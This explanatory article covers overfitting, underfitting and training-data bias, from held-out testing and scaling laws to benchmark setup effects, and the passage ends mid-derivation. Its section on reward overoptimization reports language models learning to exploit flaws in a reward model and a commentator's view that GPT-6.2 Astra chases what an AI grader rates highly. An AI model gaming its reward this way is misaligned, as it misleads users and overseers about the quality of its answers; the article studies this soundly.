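# Overfitting, underfitting and training-data bias: how testing exposes them and who is responsible for the harm

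## Training data, held-out data and three kinds of failure

Overfitting, underfitting and training-data bias are three ways a machine-learning model can go wrong even when its code contains no mistakes. Machine learning means building a program from examples instead of writing its rules by hand. A bank that wants to predict which borrowers will repay gives an algorithm the records of past borrowers, and the algorithm works out a rule for predicting from an application whether the applicant will repay. The rule overfits if it reflects chance patterns in those particular records. It underfits if it misses regularities in the records. It suffers from training-data bias if the records misrepresent the people who will apply. Lenders, courts and hospitals use such models, and large language models, which write text and software, are built by the same basic procedure.

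The usual way to find out whether a model works is to test it on examples that were not used to build it. In *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Hardt (2025) calls this split between training and test data the "one simple trick" that machine learning depends on. A short proof justifies the split, but it requires two assumptions that are easy to break in practice.

### Fitting a model to examples

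In supervised learning, the most common setting, each example pairs an input x with a label y. The input might be an applicant's income, credit history and property. The label is the answer the model should give, such as whether the borrower repaid. A model is a function f with adjustable numbers called parameters. The developer picks a loss, which scores how bad a prediction is. For numerical predictions, the loss is often the squared difference between f(x) and y. For yes-or-no predictions, the simplest loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. Hellström, Dignum and Bensch (2020), in *Bias in Machine Learning*, describe training as a search through a chosen family of functions for the one with the lowest total loss on the training set, the examples used to set the parameters.

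The search usually runs in small steps. The algorithm starts from arbitrary parameters, takes an example, works out which small change to each parameter would lower the loss on it, makes that change and moves on to another example. Hardt and Recht (2021), in *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions*, a textbook, show that the perceptron, an image classifier that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in 1957, was already an instance of this method: whenever it misclassified an image, it adjusted its coefficients. Today's language models go through the same loop with vastly more parameters. Their input is a stretch of text, and in the main phase of training the label is simply the word or word fragment that comes next. (Developers generally train on a smoother loss than the 0-or-1 kind, which is flat almost everywhere and so gives no direction for the next step. They then report the share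 of wrong answers anyway.)

Low loss on the training set is easy to get and proves very little about how a model will perform on new inputs. Hellström and colleagues point out that infinitely many functions match any set of examples perfectly, and most of them are useless. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter in the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, gives the extreme case of a program that stores every training example and looks up the label when the same input appears again. Its training error is zero if no input appears twice with different labels, but it can only guess on a new input.

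Training error is not a fair way to rank two models. The University of Edinburgh's lecture notes *Training, Testing, and Evaluating Different Models* compare a straight-line model with one that predicts the same constant for everybody. A line with zero slope is a constant, so the fitted line can never do worse than the constant on the training set, and it will nearly always do a little better, even if the data are pure noise. Whenever one model contains another as a special case, the more flexible model will fit the training data at least as well.

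### The three failures

A model overfits when it learns accidental patterns in its training data that make its predictions on new cases worse. Suppose three borrowers in a small loan dataset lived on the same street and all happened to default. A flexible enough model will predict a higher risk of default for anyone on that street, which lowers its training loss but makes its predictions for new applicants from that street less accurate.

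A model underfits when it fails to learn regularities in the data, so its error is high even on the training set. A straight line fitted to points that lie on a curve underfits. High error alone doesn't prove underfitting, though, because most problems have a noise floor, the lowest error any model could reach given the information in the inputs. For example, two loan applicants may submit identical forms, but one repays while the other loses a job and defaults. A model that sees only the forms has to make the same prediction for both applicants, so it can't be right about both.

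Training-data bias is a systematic difference between the training data and the people, cases or outcomes that the model should serve. A model can have this problem even if it fits its training data very well. *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness* (Mitchell, Potash and colleagues, 2018) uses lending as a running example. A bank can observe repayment only for people it lent to, so a model may learn from accepted applicants alone and then score everyone who applies. More examples from the same source usually reduce overfitting, as Dive into Deep Learning's *Generalization* explains, but they would not correct this bias, because more records of accepted applicants would still include nobody the bank had turned away.

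Overfitting is still not a precise notion. The University of Edinburgh notes quote Tom Mitchell's attempt to define it in his 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, where a model overfits if some alternative has higher training error but lower error on new cases. The notes object that almost every model ever fitted would meet that condition. This seems right, because there is nearly always a slightly better function that fits the sample slightly worse. The notes add that most large models are probably too simple in some respects and fit the noise too closely in others, so a single model can overfit and underfit at once. The term is still useful for comparing a model with a particular achievable alternative, such as a smaller model that would do better on new cases.

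### Several meanings of "bias"

In statistics, bias is a property of an estimator, a procedure that uses a sample to estimate an unknown number. The bias is the average of the estimates over all possible samples, minus the true value. An estimator with zero bias can still be far off on any one sample, but its errors average out over many samples. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), published by the US standards agency NIST, makes the same distinction between systematic distortion and random error.

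Bias is easily confused with chance error. *Fuck the Algorithm* (2025), a paper on the concepts behind algorithmic bias, defines estimator bias as the difference between a value in one sample and the value in the whole population. By that definition, a random sample that happens to contain a lot of tall people is biased. Under the standard definition, this is chance error, and a second sample would probably be closer to the population value. The paper also gives an example of bias in the standard sense, a survey sign-up sheet posted too high on the wall, which would keep missing short people each time the survey was repeated.

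Strictly speaking, then, a dataset cannot be biased, as Mitchell and colleagues concede in a footnote. When people call data biased, they usually have one of two complaints, which Mitchell and colleagues call statistical and societal bias. Statistical bias is a mismatch between the sample and the world as it is, caused by who is in the data or how they were measured. Societal bias occurs when the data accurately record an unjust world. The definition of training-data bias given above covers statistical bias. It covers societal bias only where the recorded outcomes differ from those the model should serve, and people may well disagree about which outcomes those are.

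Bias can also mean unfair treatment, as it often does in newspapers. *A Review of Fairness and A Practical Guide* (2024) quotes an international technical standard that defines bias as any "systematic difference in the treatment of certain objects, people, or groups". This definition has to be neutral, since a loan model is meant to treat people with different credit histories differently. The review therefore uses "unfairness" only for differences that wrong somebody. A model can treat people fairly despite biased data, or unfairly despite representative data. Hellström and colleagues catalogue more than a dozen uses of "bias" and conclude that bias in the process of building a model may or may not appear in the model's behaviour, and that its influence is sometimes good.

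One use of "bias" in their catalogue is inductive bias, the preference for some functions over others, such as straight lines over irregular curves. Every learner needs it, but a model with too little overfits by fitting noise, and a model with too much underfits.

### Splitting the data three ways

Training error is a poor measure of how well a model will do on new data, so developers hold some examples back, usually by dividing the data into three parts. They fit the model's parameters on the training set, then use the validation set to choose between models, or between settings that training does not adjust, such as the size of a neural network. They use the held-out test set only to estimate the error of the model they finally chose.

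Splitting the data into two parts, one for training and one for validation, is not enough. An example in the University of Edinburgh notes fits curves of increasing flexibility to a handful of points. Training error falls steadily as flexibility increases. On the validation points, the quadratic does badly because it is too inflexible, and the ninth-degree curve does badly because it swings between the training points. The fifth-degree curve does best, with the fourth to seventh close together. The fifth-degree curve is therefore a reasonable choice, but its validation error is now likely to be too low as an estimate of its error on new data, because a curve can have the lowest validation error partly by luck.

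The luck can be substantial. Suppose 20 classifiers each have a true error of 10%, make their mistakes independently, and are scored on 1,000 validation cases. Chance alone moves each score by about one percentage point either way, and the best of the 20 will on average show an error of about 8.2%. That model is no better than the others, and its error on a test set that had no part in the choice will be around 10%.

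The EU Artificial Intelligence Act makes the same division in law. Article 3 defines training data as data for fitting a system's "learnable parameters", validation data as data for tuning the rest, among other things "to prevent underfitting or overfitting", and testing data as data for an independent evaluation. Everyday practice is looser. Dive into Deep Learning, for example, acknowledges that its experiments have no true test sets and that the accuracies it reports are really validation accuracies.

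Testing on held-out data is about as old as machine learning. In 1959 Bill Highleyman and Louis Kamentsky at Bell Labs began scanning handwritten letters and digits, 1,800 characters from 50 writers, and reported that they could not reproduce Woody Bledsoe's results with his recognition method. Bledsoe asked for the data, trained on the characters from 40 of the writers, tested on those from the other 10, and got an error of about 60%. Hardt and Recht, who tell the story, think this may have been the first train-test split. Highleyman's *The Design and Analysis of Pattern Recognition Experiments* (1962) then formally analysed how accurate an error estimate from separate test patterns is and how it improves with more of them. Testing on the training data was still common enough in 1973 for Richard Duda and Peter Hart to warn against it in their textbook. Shared datasets became widespread only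 in the late 1980s, with a repository at the University of California, Irvine, and a US government programme on speech recognition, whose TIMIT recordings came with a fixed division into training and test parts.

### What the held-out average estimates

Let P stand for the source of the cases, a probability distribution over pairs (x, y), and let ℓ be a loss between 0 and 1. With a training set S of m examples and a held-out test set T of n examples, the three errors of a model f are:

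$$\text{training error:}\quad R_S(f) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{(x,y)\in S} \ell(f(x),y)$$

$$\text{population error:}\quad R(f) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\,[\ell(f(x),y)]$$

$$\text{held-out error:}\quad R_T(f) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(x,y)\in T} \ell(f(x),y)$$

Population error is the one that matters, but nobody can compute it because nobody has all of P. The other two can be computed because they are averages over stored examples. The difference R(f) − R_S(f) is the generalization gap, which developers estimate by R_T(f) − R_S(f). A small gap doesn't by itself make a model useful. Hardt and Recht note that a model which always gives the same answer generalizes perfectly but is almost always useless, because its training error is as bad as its error on everything else.

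Now suppose that the developer settled on f without using T, and that every test case comes from P. Then the expected loss of f on any single test case is R(f), by definition. An average of n quantities that each have expectation R(f) also has expectation R(f):

$$\mathbb{E}[R_T(f)] = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}[\ell(f(x_i),y_i)] = R(f).$$

Held-out error is an unbiased estimate of population error. "Unbiased" here means that the estimate is correct on average, not that the model treats people fairly.

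The argument fails for training error because the fitted model depends on S. It is possible to see which way the error goes. Write f̂ for the model with the lowest training error in the family and f* for the one with the lowest population error. On the training set f̂ does at least as well as f*, so R_S(f̂) ≤ R_S(f*). Since f* does not depend on which examples landed in S, the expectation of R_S(f*) is R(f*). And no model in the family has a lower population error than f*. Putting these together:

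$$\mathbb{E}[R_S(\hat f)] \;\le\; R(f^*) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[R(\hat f)].$$

On average, then, the training error of the best-fitting model is too low, or at best exactly right.

### How large a test set must be

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on the one test set that a developer actually has. An inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far:

$$P\big(|R_T(f) - R(f)| \ge \varepsilon\big) \;\le\; 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2).$$

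It holds for any source and any model fixed in advance, provided the test cases are independent of one another. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives the 95% margin, ε = √(ln 40 / 2n). With 10,000 test cases, ε is 0.0136, or about 1.4 percentage points. If a classifier gets 8% of them wrong, a population error from 6.6% to 9.4% is compatible with that result. The 95% means that at least 95% of the test sets of that size that the developer might have collected would give a score within the margin.

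Because n sits under a square root, halving the margin takes four times the data. A margin of exactly one point needs about 18,400 cases. (Dive into Deep Learning arrives at about 15,000, because it uses a one-sided version of the inequality, which limits the error in one direction only.)

Hoeffding's bound has to hold for every possible error rate, so its margins are often wider than necessary. The normal approximation, which is based on the bell curve, uses the error rate itself and gives tighter margins, especially for accurate models. But it is rough when the model makes only a few mistakes on the test set.

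| Test cases | 95% margin by Hoeffding's bound | Normal approximation, error near 50% | Normal approximation, error near 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±13.6 points | ±9.8 points | ±4.3 points |
| 1,000 | ±4.3 points | ±3.1 points | ±1.4 points |
| 10,000 | ±1.4 points | ±1.0 points | ±0.4 points |
| 40,000 | ±0.7 points | ±0.5 points | ±0.2 points |

Many popular benchmarks, the shared test sets on which researchers compare models, have around 10,000 cases, and Dive into Deep Learning remarks that thousands of papers a year celebrate improvements of a percentage point or less. This criticism is fair for models with middling error rates. It is less fair for very accurate models, as the last column of the table suggests, or for two models that face the same test cases and tend to fail on the same ones, because the difference between their scores then varies less than either score does. Hardt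 and Recht calculate that a model with population error above ε has a probability of at most e^(−εn) of making no mistakes on n cases, so a perfect score on 10,000 cases makes an error rate above 0.03% implausible at the 95% level.

These formulas depend on the number of test cases, not on the size of the population or the share of the data that the developer set aside. According to the University of Edinburgh notes, the common split of 80% for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing therefore has no real justification, except that nobody is likely to question it. Highleyman (1962) had concluded that the share for testing should never be smaller than the share for design. Current practice is to use the smaller share for testing, which is workable with large datasets because 1% of a million examples is still 10,000 test cases.

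Testers should also check whether the test cases are independent of one another. Bledsoe's ten test writers supplied 360 characters, but a person who writes an odd G tends to write an odd Q as well, so he learned less from those 360 than he would have from one character from each of 360 people. In such a case the average is still unbiased, but the margin of error is wider than the formula gives.

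When there is too little data to set a separate part aside, developers often use K-fold cross-validation. They divide the data into K parts, commonly five or ten, and fit the model K times, each time leaving out a different part and measuring the error on it. They then average the K results. Every example is used for both fitting and testing, but never for the same fitted model. The method works well for choosing settings, after which the developer refits the chosen model on all the data. It works less well for estimating the final model's error. Each of the K models is fitted to less data than the final one, so the average tends to be slightly too high. The K scores also depend on one another, since with five parts any two models share three quarters of their training examples, so Hoeffding's bound does not apply to the average. If the developer also used the same scores to choose the settings,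 the winner's score is too low for the reason given earlier, and a second round of cross-validation is needed inside each part. The University of Edinburgh notes warn beginners that all this "can be a confusing and costly mess".

### Two assumptions that can break

The proof that held-out error is unbiased used two facts about the test set, and the method can fail at either.

The model must be independent of the test set. A developer who looks at the test score, changes the model and tests again has begun to choose the model by its test score. Information from the test data can also reach training less visibly, for instance when the text that trains a language model includes questions from an exam later used to test it. In both cases f depends on T, so we can no longer assume that each test case has an expected loss of R(f), just as we could not for the training set. Without that guarantee,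 the estimate may be very wrong or hardly wrong at all.

The test cases must also come from the same source as the cases the model will be used on. The University of Edinburgh notes call this a big assumption "which is usually wrong, because the world will change". MNIST, for many years the standard collection of handwritten digits, shows why the source matters. Hardt and Recht recount that the original training digits came from employees of the US Census Bureau and the original test digits from high-school students. The makers of MNIST mixed the two groups and split the mixture into new training and test sets. Test error then became a sound estimate of error on that mixture, but the standard test no longer measured how well a model trained on one kind of writer performs on another.

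A random split doesn't expose training-data bias, because the test set shares the bias. If a bank's file contains only applicants it accepted, the average held-out error is an accurate estimate of the model's error on people like them. Adding test cases makes this estimate more precise but brings it no closer to the error on all applicants. Held-out error from the same file can expose overfitting and, compared with training error, can point to underfitting. To learn how the model does on the people it used to reject, the bank would need outcomes from some of them, for example by lending to a random few it would otherwise have turned down.

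## Telling overfitting from underfitting by measured error

A developer needs three numbers to tell whether a model overfits or underfits: the noise floor, the model's training error, and its error on cases kept out of fitting. The noise floor matters because an error of 9% on new cases is close to the best possible if the floor is 8%, but poor if the floor is 1%. If training error is far above the floor, the model underfits. If held-out error is far above training error, much of what the model learned does not carry over to new cases, which usually means it overfits.

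### Estimating the noise floor

The noise floor is the hardest of the three numbers to measure, because it is a property of the problem and not of any model. Sometimes the data give a direct estimate. Suppose a loan file contains large groups of applicants who submitted identical forms. The share of applicants whose outcome was the less common one in their group is then an estimate of the floor. (With groups of two or three the estimate comes out too low, because the majority in a tiny group is partly a matter of chance.)

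Identical inputs are rare in images or speech, so developers instead use human error to estimate the lowest achievable error. If careful readers who see only what the model sees misread 2% of a set of handwritten digits, the lowest achievable error is at most 2% and may well be lower. Human error is almost no guide for tasks that people do badly, such as predicting who will default on a loan.

It also helps to know the error of a trivial model. If 10% of a bank's borrowers default, a program that predicts repayment for everybody has an error of 10%, and a model with an error of 9% has learned very little. The University of Edinburgh notes recommend running such a baseline first, and warn that a model which cannot beat a constant prediction on its own training data probably has a bug. It makes sense to rule out a bug before diagnosing underfitting and paying for a larger model. The notes also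 recommend measuring training and held-out error in the same way. Many training procedures add a penalty for complicated functions to the loss, and including it in only one of the two measurements makes the gap between them meaningless.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer trains four models on the same examples and measures each model's error on the same held-out cases. These cases are a validation set because the developer is still choosing between models. The problem has a noise floor of 5%.

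| Model | Training error | Held-out error | Training error minus floor | Generalization gap | Held-out error minus floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28% | 29% | 23 points | 1 point | 24 points |
| B | 7% | 9% | 2 points | 2 points | 4 points |
| C | 0% | 16% | −5 points | 16 points | 11 points |
| D | 0% | 8% | −5 points | 8 points | 3 points |

Model A underfits. It gets more than a quarter of its training examples wrong, though the lowest achievable error is 5%, and does about as badly on new cases. More examples of the same kind would hardly help, because A can't fit the ones it has.

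Model C overfits. It gets every training example right, although about one label in 20 differs from the best possible prediction from the input. C can only have matched those labels by memorising them. On new cases, it is wrong twice as often as D.

D has memorised its training set too, and its gap is four times B's, but it is still the best of the four because it makes the fewest mistakes on new cases. Some developers would reject it anyway. The Edinburgh notes describe people rejecting the model with the lowest validation error because its gap was larger than the others', and call the decision misguided. I agree, if error on new cases is what matters. A has the smallest gap in the table and is the worst model. By Tom Mitchell's definition, C overfits relative to B because it has lower training error but higher error on new cases, while D does not because it has lower error than B on both.

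The gap is still useful for deciding what to try next. D has no training error left to remove, so it can improve only by generalizing better, through more data or through regularization, which means changes to training that discourage complicated fits. B might also gain a little from a larger model.

The errors of B and D are close enough that chance could explain the difference. If the two models make their mistakes independently, the 95% margin on that difference is about 2.4 points with 1,000 validation cases, so a one-point lead is weak evidence that one model is better. With 10,000 cases the margin is about 0.8 points, and the lead is probably real. The developer would then measure D's error once on the held-out test set and report it.

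### Learning curves and early stopping

Each pair of errors in the table describes one finished model. A learning curve plots training error and validation error against something the developer can vary, usually training time, counted in epochs (full passes through the training set), or the number of training examples. The curve's shape often suggests a remedy. To plot error against the number of examples, a developer trains the same kind of model from scratch on, for example, an eighth of the examples, then a quarter, a half and all of them. As examples are added, training error normally rises, because a larger set is harder to memorise, and validation error normally falls.

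| Shape of the curves | Likely problem | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Over time, both errors are still falling when training ends | Too little training | Longer training |
| Over time, both errors level off close together and well above the floor | Underfitting | A larger model, more informative inputs or weaker regularization |
| Over time, training error keeps falling while validation error turns upward | Overfitting | Early stopping, stronger regularization or more data |
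| Over data size, the two errors are far apart and validation error is still falling | Too few examples for this model | More data |
| Over data size, the two errors have met | None that more of the same data would cure | A larger model if the errors are above the floor |

Early stopping means ending the training run when validation error stops improving. In a simple version, the developer checks validation error every few epochs, saves the parameters each time, and goes back to the previous version as soon as the error rises. In practice validation error fluctuates and a single rise may be chance, so developers usually wait for several checks in a row without a new best score and then restore the best version. This makes the number of epochs one more setting chosen on the validation set.

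A stopping rule can also end training too soon, because in some models validation error falls again after rising (double descent) or drops long after training error has reached zero (grokking).

The remedies also take very different amounts of time. Early stopping shortens training, while collecting twice as many medical images may take years, so it makes sense to draw the data-size curve before collecting more. If going from a quarter of the examples to half lowered validation error by two points, and going from half to all of them lowered it by one, another doubling will probably lower it by about half a point. Language-model developers use formulas to extrapolate in the same way over far larger ranges.

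### How language models came to get more data

A large language model can have almost no gap between training and held-out error even if its training was badly planned. Until recently, most of these models were trained on each piece of text only once. The training program records the loss on each new token (a word or word fragment) before it adjusts the parameters, so as long as the text has few duplicates, the training loss is already a loss on unseen text. Researchers had to compare many training runs of different sizes to find out what was wrong.

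The best-known comparison is by Hoffmann and colleagues, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models, with 70 million to more than 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They then fitted a formula for the loss L of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The constants E, A, B, α and β come from the fit. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026) explain in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* that E is the loss that remains however large the model and the dataset become, because the next word is rarely certain. It is an estimate of the noise floor, obtained by extrapolation. The second term is the loss added when the model is too small to represent all the patterns in language, and the third is the loss added when there is too little data.

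Computing power limits both N and D, since training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations. For a fixed C, a larger model has to train on fewer tokens. Substituting D = C/(6N) into the formula and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives the best compromise:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}}$$

Hoffmann and colleagues found that α and β were nearly equal. The condition then reduces to (D/N)^α = B/A, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget, and doubling the model size requires doubling the data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the derivation and notes that with α near 0.35, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter corresponds to B ≈ 2.85A.

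Developers at the time were far from that ratio, because they had been enlarging their models while keeping the amount of data about the same. GPT-3 had 1.7 training tokens per parameter and DeepMind's Gopher about one, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). With the constants just given, the data term for a model like Gopher would be nearly three times the model-size term. To test the prediction, Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla with about as much computing power as Gopher, but with a quarter of the parameters (70 billion instead of 280 billion) and four times as much text. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, more than seven points higher than Gopher. It beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks, which showed that the large models of 2022 had trained on too little data for their size.

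Developers have since trained models on far more data per parameter than Chinchilla's 20 tokens. That ratio minimises loss for a given amount of training computation, but a company that serves a model to millions of people also pays each time the model runs, and a small model is cheaper to run. Meta trained the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on roughly 1,900 tokens per parameter. With the same illustrative constants, its data term would be only about a fifth of its model-size term. Developers call such models "overtrained", a confusing term because they are not overfitted. The extra training lowered their held-out loss, although a larger model trained on fewer tokens would have reached a lower loss with the same computation.

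*Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds another reason to overtrain. Many systems now sample several answers to each question, which multiplies the cost of running the model and makes a small one more attractive still. (The paper gives Llama 2 7B's training data as about 290 times the recommended ratio. The figure is really its number of tokens per parameter, so the multiple is about 14.)

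### What repeating the data does

The Chinchilla formula assumes that every token is new, but good text is running short. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that the computing power used for pre-training grows fourfold a year, while the supply of web text grows by 3%. Developers can make up the difference by training on the same text several times, but this brings back ordinary overfitting.

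Early results were reassuring. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 models, some of them for hundreds of epochs. One model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times. Its held-out loss ended only 0.5% higher than that of an identical model that had seen 178 billion different tokens once. They summarised the results by converting repeated text into an equivalent amount of fresh text. If U is the number of unique tokens and R the number of passes after the first, the equivalent is

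$$D' = U + U R^{*}\left(1 - e^{-R/R^{*}}\right),$$

where the fitted constant R* is about 15. Four epochs are then worth about 3.7 epochs of fresh text and 16 epochs about 10.5, and no amount of repetition is worth more than 16.

D′ never falls as R grows, so under this formula extra repetition can stop helping but cannot increase loss. However, Muennighoff and colleagues reported that loss rose partway through some heavily repeated runs, such as those with 44 epochs. They left this out of the formula because they expected suitable regularization to prevent it.

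Research since then has measured the harm and largely supported that expectation. Kim and colleagues trained models on only 200 million tokens. With standard settings, held-out loss eventually rose with more epochs, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million, even after tuning the number of epochs for each. They then increased weight decay, a form of regularization that shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, so a parameter stays large only if fitting the data keeps increasing its size. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one, and with it held-out loss fell steadily as the models grew.

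Averaging the predictions of several separately trained models lowered the loss further. Kim and colleagues estimate that a single model of unlimited size would reach a loss of 3.43 on this dataset, while averaging an unlimited number of 300-million-parameter models would reach 3.34, or 3.27 with settings tuned for averaging. Those settings used more epochs and less weight decay, so each model in the best group was more overfitted than is best for a model used alone. These limits apply to 200 million tokens and would fall with more text, so they are not noise floors. A developer who tried only one training method could easily mistake its limit for the limit of the data.

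Lovelace and colleagues put the harm into the formula. They keep the Chinchilla terms, count repeated tokens as if they were fresh, and add a penalty, which in its simplest form is

$$P \cdot R \cdot \frac{N}{U}.$$

The penalty grows with each extra pass and with the number of parameters per unique token, much as one would expect of a model with room to memorise its data. They tested a more flexible version of the formula against two others by training a model with the settings each gives for 500 million unique tokens and a budget of 2 × 10¹⁹ operations. The Chinchilla formula gives 700 million parameters and 10 epochs, and that model's perplexity (a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, lower being better) was 20.4. The formula of Muennighoff and colleagues gives 950 million parameters and 7 epochs, which produced a perplexity of 19.3. The more flexible version gives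 2.2 billion parameters and only 3 epochs, which produced 17.7. Raising weight decay to ten times the standard value cut the penalty coefficient P by about 70%.

*Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) separates the diagnoses even more explicitly, with one term for a model that is too small, one for too little training and one for overfitting. The overfitting term grows with model size and shrinks with the amount of unique data.

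How many epochs are too many depends on how models are compared. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) measured the value of repeated text by how much fresh text would have given the same loss. A token seen in a second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to half that of fresh ones after four or five epochs for models trained on up to 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter. The best number of epochs dropped from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion when every model trained on the same fixed text, but it barely changed when the amount of unique text grew in step with the model. Chai and Xiong attribute much of the earlier disagreement about whether repetition harms large models more than small ones to this difference in design.

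They also found that about a quarter of the runs that repeated data, among those they could check, ended with a higher loss than the same model had after one pass, so the extra training had made those models worse. The spacing of the repeats mattered as well as the number of epochs. Replaying each chunk of text several times in a row, instead of spreading the repeats over the run, raised loss by up to 0.46 bits per byte, a very large difference for these experiments.

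Researchers still disagree about how many epochs to use. Lovelace and colleagues find that beyond some budget a developer should use fewer epochs as the model grows, whereas Chai and Xiong find that epochs and model size should grow together until loss stops improving, at five or six epochs in their examples. Chai and Xiong kept one training recipe throughout, so their stopping point might well change with the much stronger weight decay that Kim and colleagues recommend. All three groups worked mainly with models of at most about 2 billion parameters, so the exact epoch counts may not hold for models hundreds of times larger. The general finding that a few passes over the data do little harm but many can do more is much more likely to hold.

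### Overfitting to a learned reward

After a language model has learned to predict text, developers usually train it further to give answers that people prefer. People can't rate millions of answers, so developers collect a limited number of comparisons, in which a person picks the better of two answers, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict those choices. They then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model only approximates human judgement, so if this training goes far enough, the language model learns to produce answers that the reward model overrates, and its score keeps rising while its answers get worse.

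Gao and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) calls this overoptimization. Measuring it with people would have taken an enormous number of ratings, so the experiment used a "gold-standard" reward model in their place. The gold model labelled pairs of answers, a second reward model learned from those labels, and the language model then trained against the second one only. This let the researchers compare the score that training was raising with the score that was supposed to matter. As a function of distance from the starting model, the gold score after reinforcement learning followed the curve

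$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much the probabilities of different answers have changed. (α and β are fitted constants, unrelated to those in the Chinchilla formula.) Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). The gold score is back at its starting level at e^(α/β), which is e, or about 2.7, times as far out. By that point, training has undone all of its own benefit by the gold model's standard, even though the reward it was maximising is higher than ever.

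The pattern resembles ordinary overfitting, with the reward model's score corresponding to training error and the gold score to held-out error. Early stopping works for the same reason, as long as the developer has an independent measure of quality to decide when to stop. But the usual held-out test can miss the problem. A reward model may accurately predict human choices between new answers from the original language model, and still be badly wrong about the unusual answers that the language model learns to produce later in training. The developer has to get independent judgements of the language model's answers as it changes during training.

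Newer methods skip the separate reward model and adjust the language model directly on the comparisons, but the problem remains. Rafailov and colleagues' *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits these methods well when GPT-4 judges the quality of the answers. Longer answers are an obvious way to inflate a score, but correcting for length did not reduce overoptimization and may have made it worse. The benefit of more comparison data is less clear. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues varied the amount but found no clean law for its effect.

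Both experiments used one model to stand in for people, so they measured how far a reward diverged from another model's judgement, not how much quality users lost. Evidence from released products is mostly informal. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, finds OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra very good at pursuing what an AI grader would rate highly, which may not be what the user intended. This is consistent with overoptimization, but it's one reviewer's judgement and other causes could produce the same behaviour.

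### When the test setup lowers the score

A low score on new tasks can be caused by something outside the model rather than by underfitting. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out by trial and error. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026) reported that the benchmark's organisers confirmed the result. That run used a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3%, according to the organisers' figures that Mowshowitz quotes. The model's parameters were identical in both runs, so a failure to learn during training can't explain the difference of about 30 points.

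The difference came from what the model could remember during a game. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes this problem in an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official test program discarded the model's private reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again from a record of past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the program also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and had long histories summarised instead of cut, the score on the benchmark's public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

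OpenAI has an interest in the higher number, but the organisers found the same effect when they tested GPT-6 Astra, the predecessor of 6.2, on both setups. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores for the model of 62.7% on the standard setup, where it carries forward only the notes it writes, and 99.9% on the adapted one. At the lowest reasoning setting, the scores were 35.2% and 96.7% respectively.

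ARC Prize still keeps the standard setup because it treats every company's model alike, and because the organisers think a truly general AI should manage under those conditions. But a customer who will use the model through OpenAI's own products learns more from the adapted score. The score jumped when only the setup changed, so a low score alone doesn't show underfitting. Before blaming underfitting, a tester should rerun the same model with different memory, tools and instructions, and check the scoring too, since some tests in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified reject correct programs.

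The human baseline can depend just as much on how testers measure it. ARC Prize reports that people can solve all of the ARC-AGI-3 games. But the benchmark's score depends on how few moves a player needs compared with a human reference, and OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48% by that measure. A model that scored 50% would therefore be slightly better than the average tester but far below GPT-6.2 Astra's score.

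## What theory can and cannot say about error on new data

Measuring error on new cases uses up labelled examples that could have gone into training. Researchers use learning theory to calculate an upper limit on that error from facts about the training, such as the number of examples, the family of functions the algorithm could choose from and the training error it reached. The classical theory works fairly well for small models. For large neural networks, its limits are so high that any error rate would fall within them, and since 2016 researchers have argued about whether the theory needs replacing or whether an older branch of it was already adequate.

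### Bias and variance

The bias–variance decomposition splits the expected error of a training procedure into three parts. Suppose each label is y = g(x) + noise, where g is the true pattern and the noise has mean zero and variance σ². Let f_S be the model that the procedure produces from training set S, and let f̄ be the average of f_S over all training sets of the same size. Under squared loss, the expected error at an input x is

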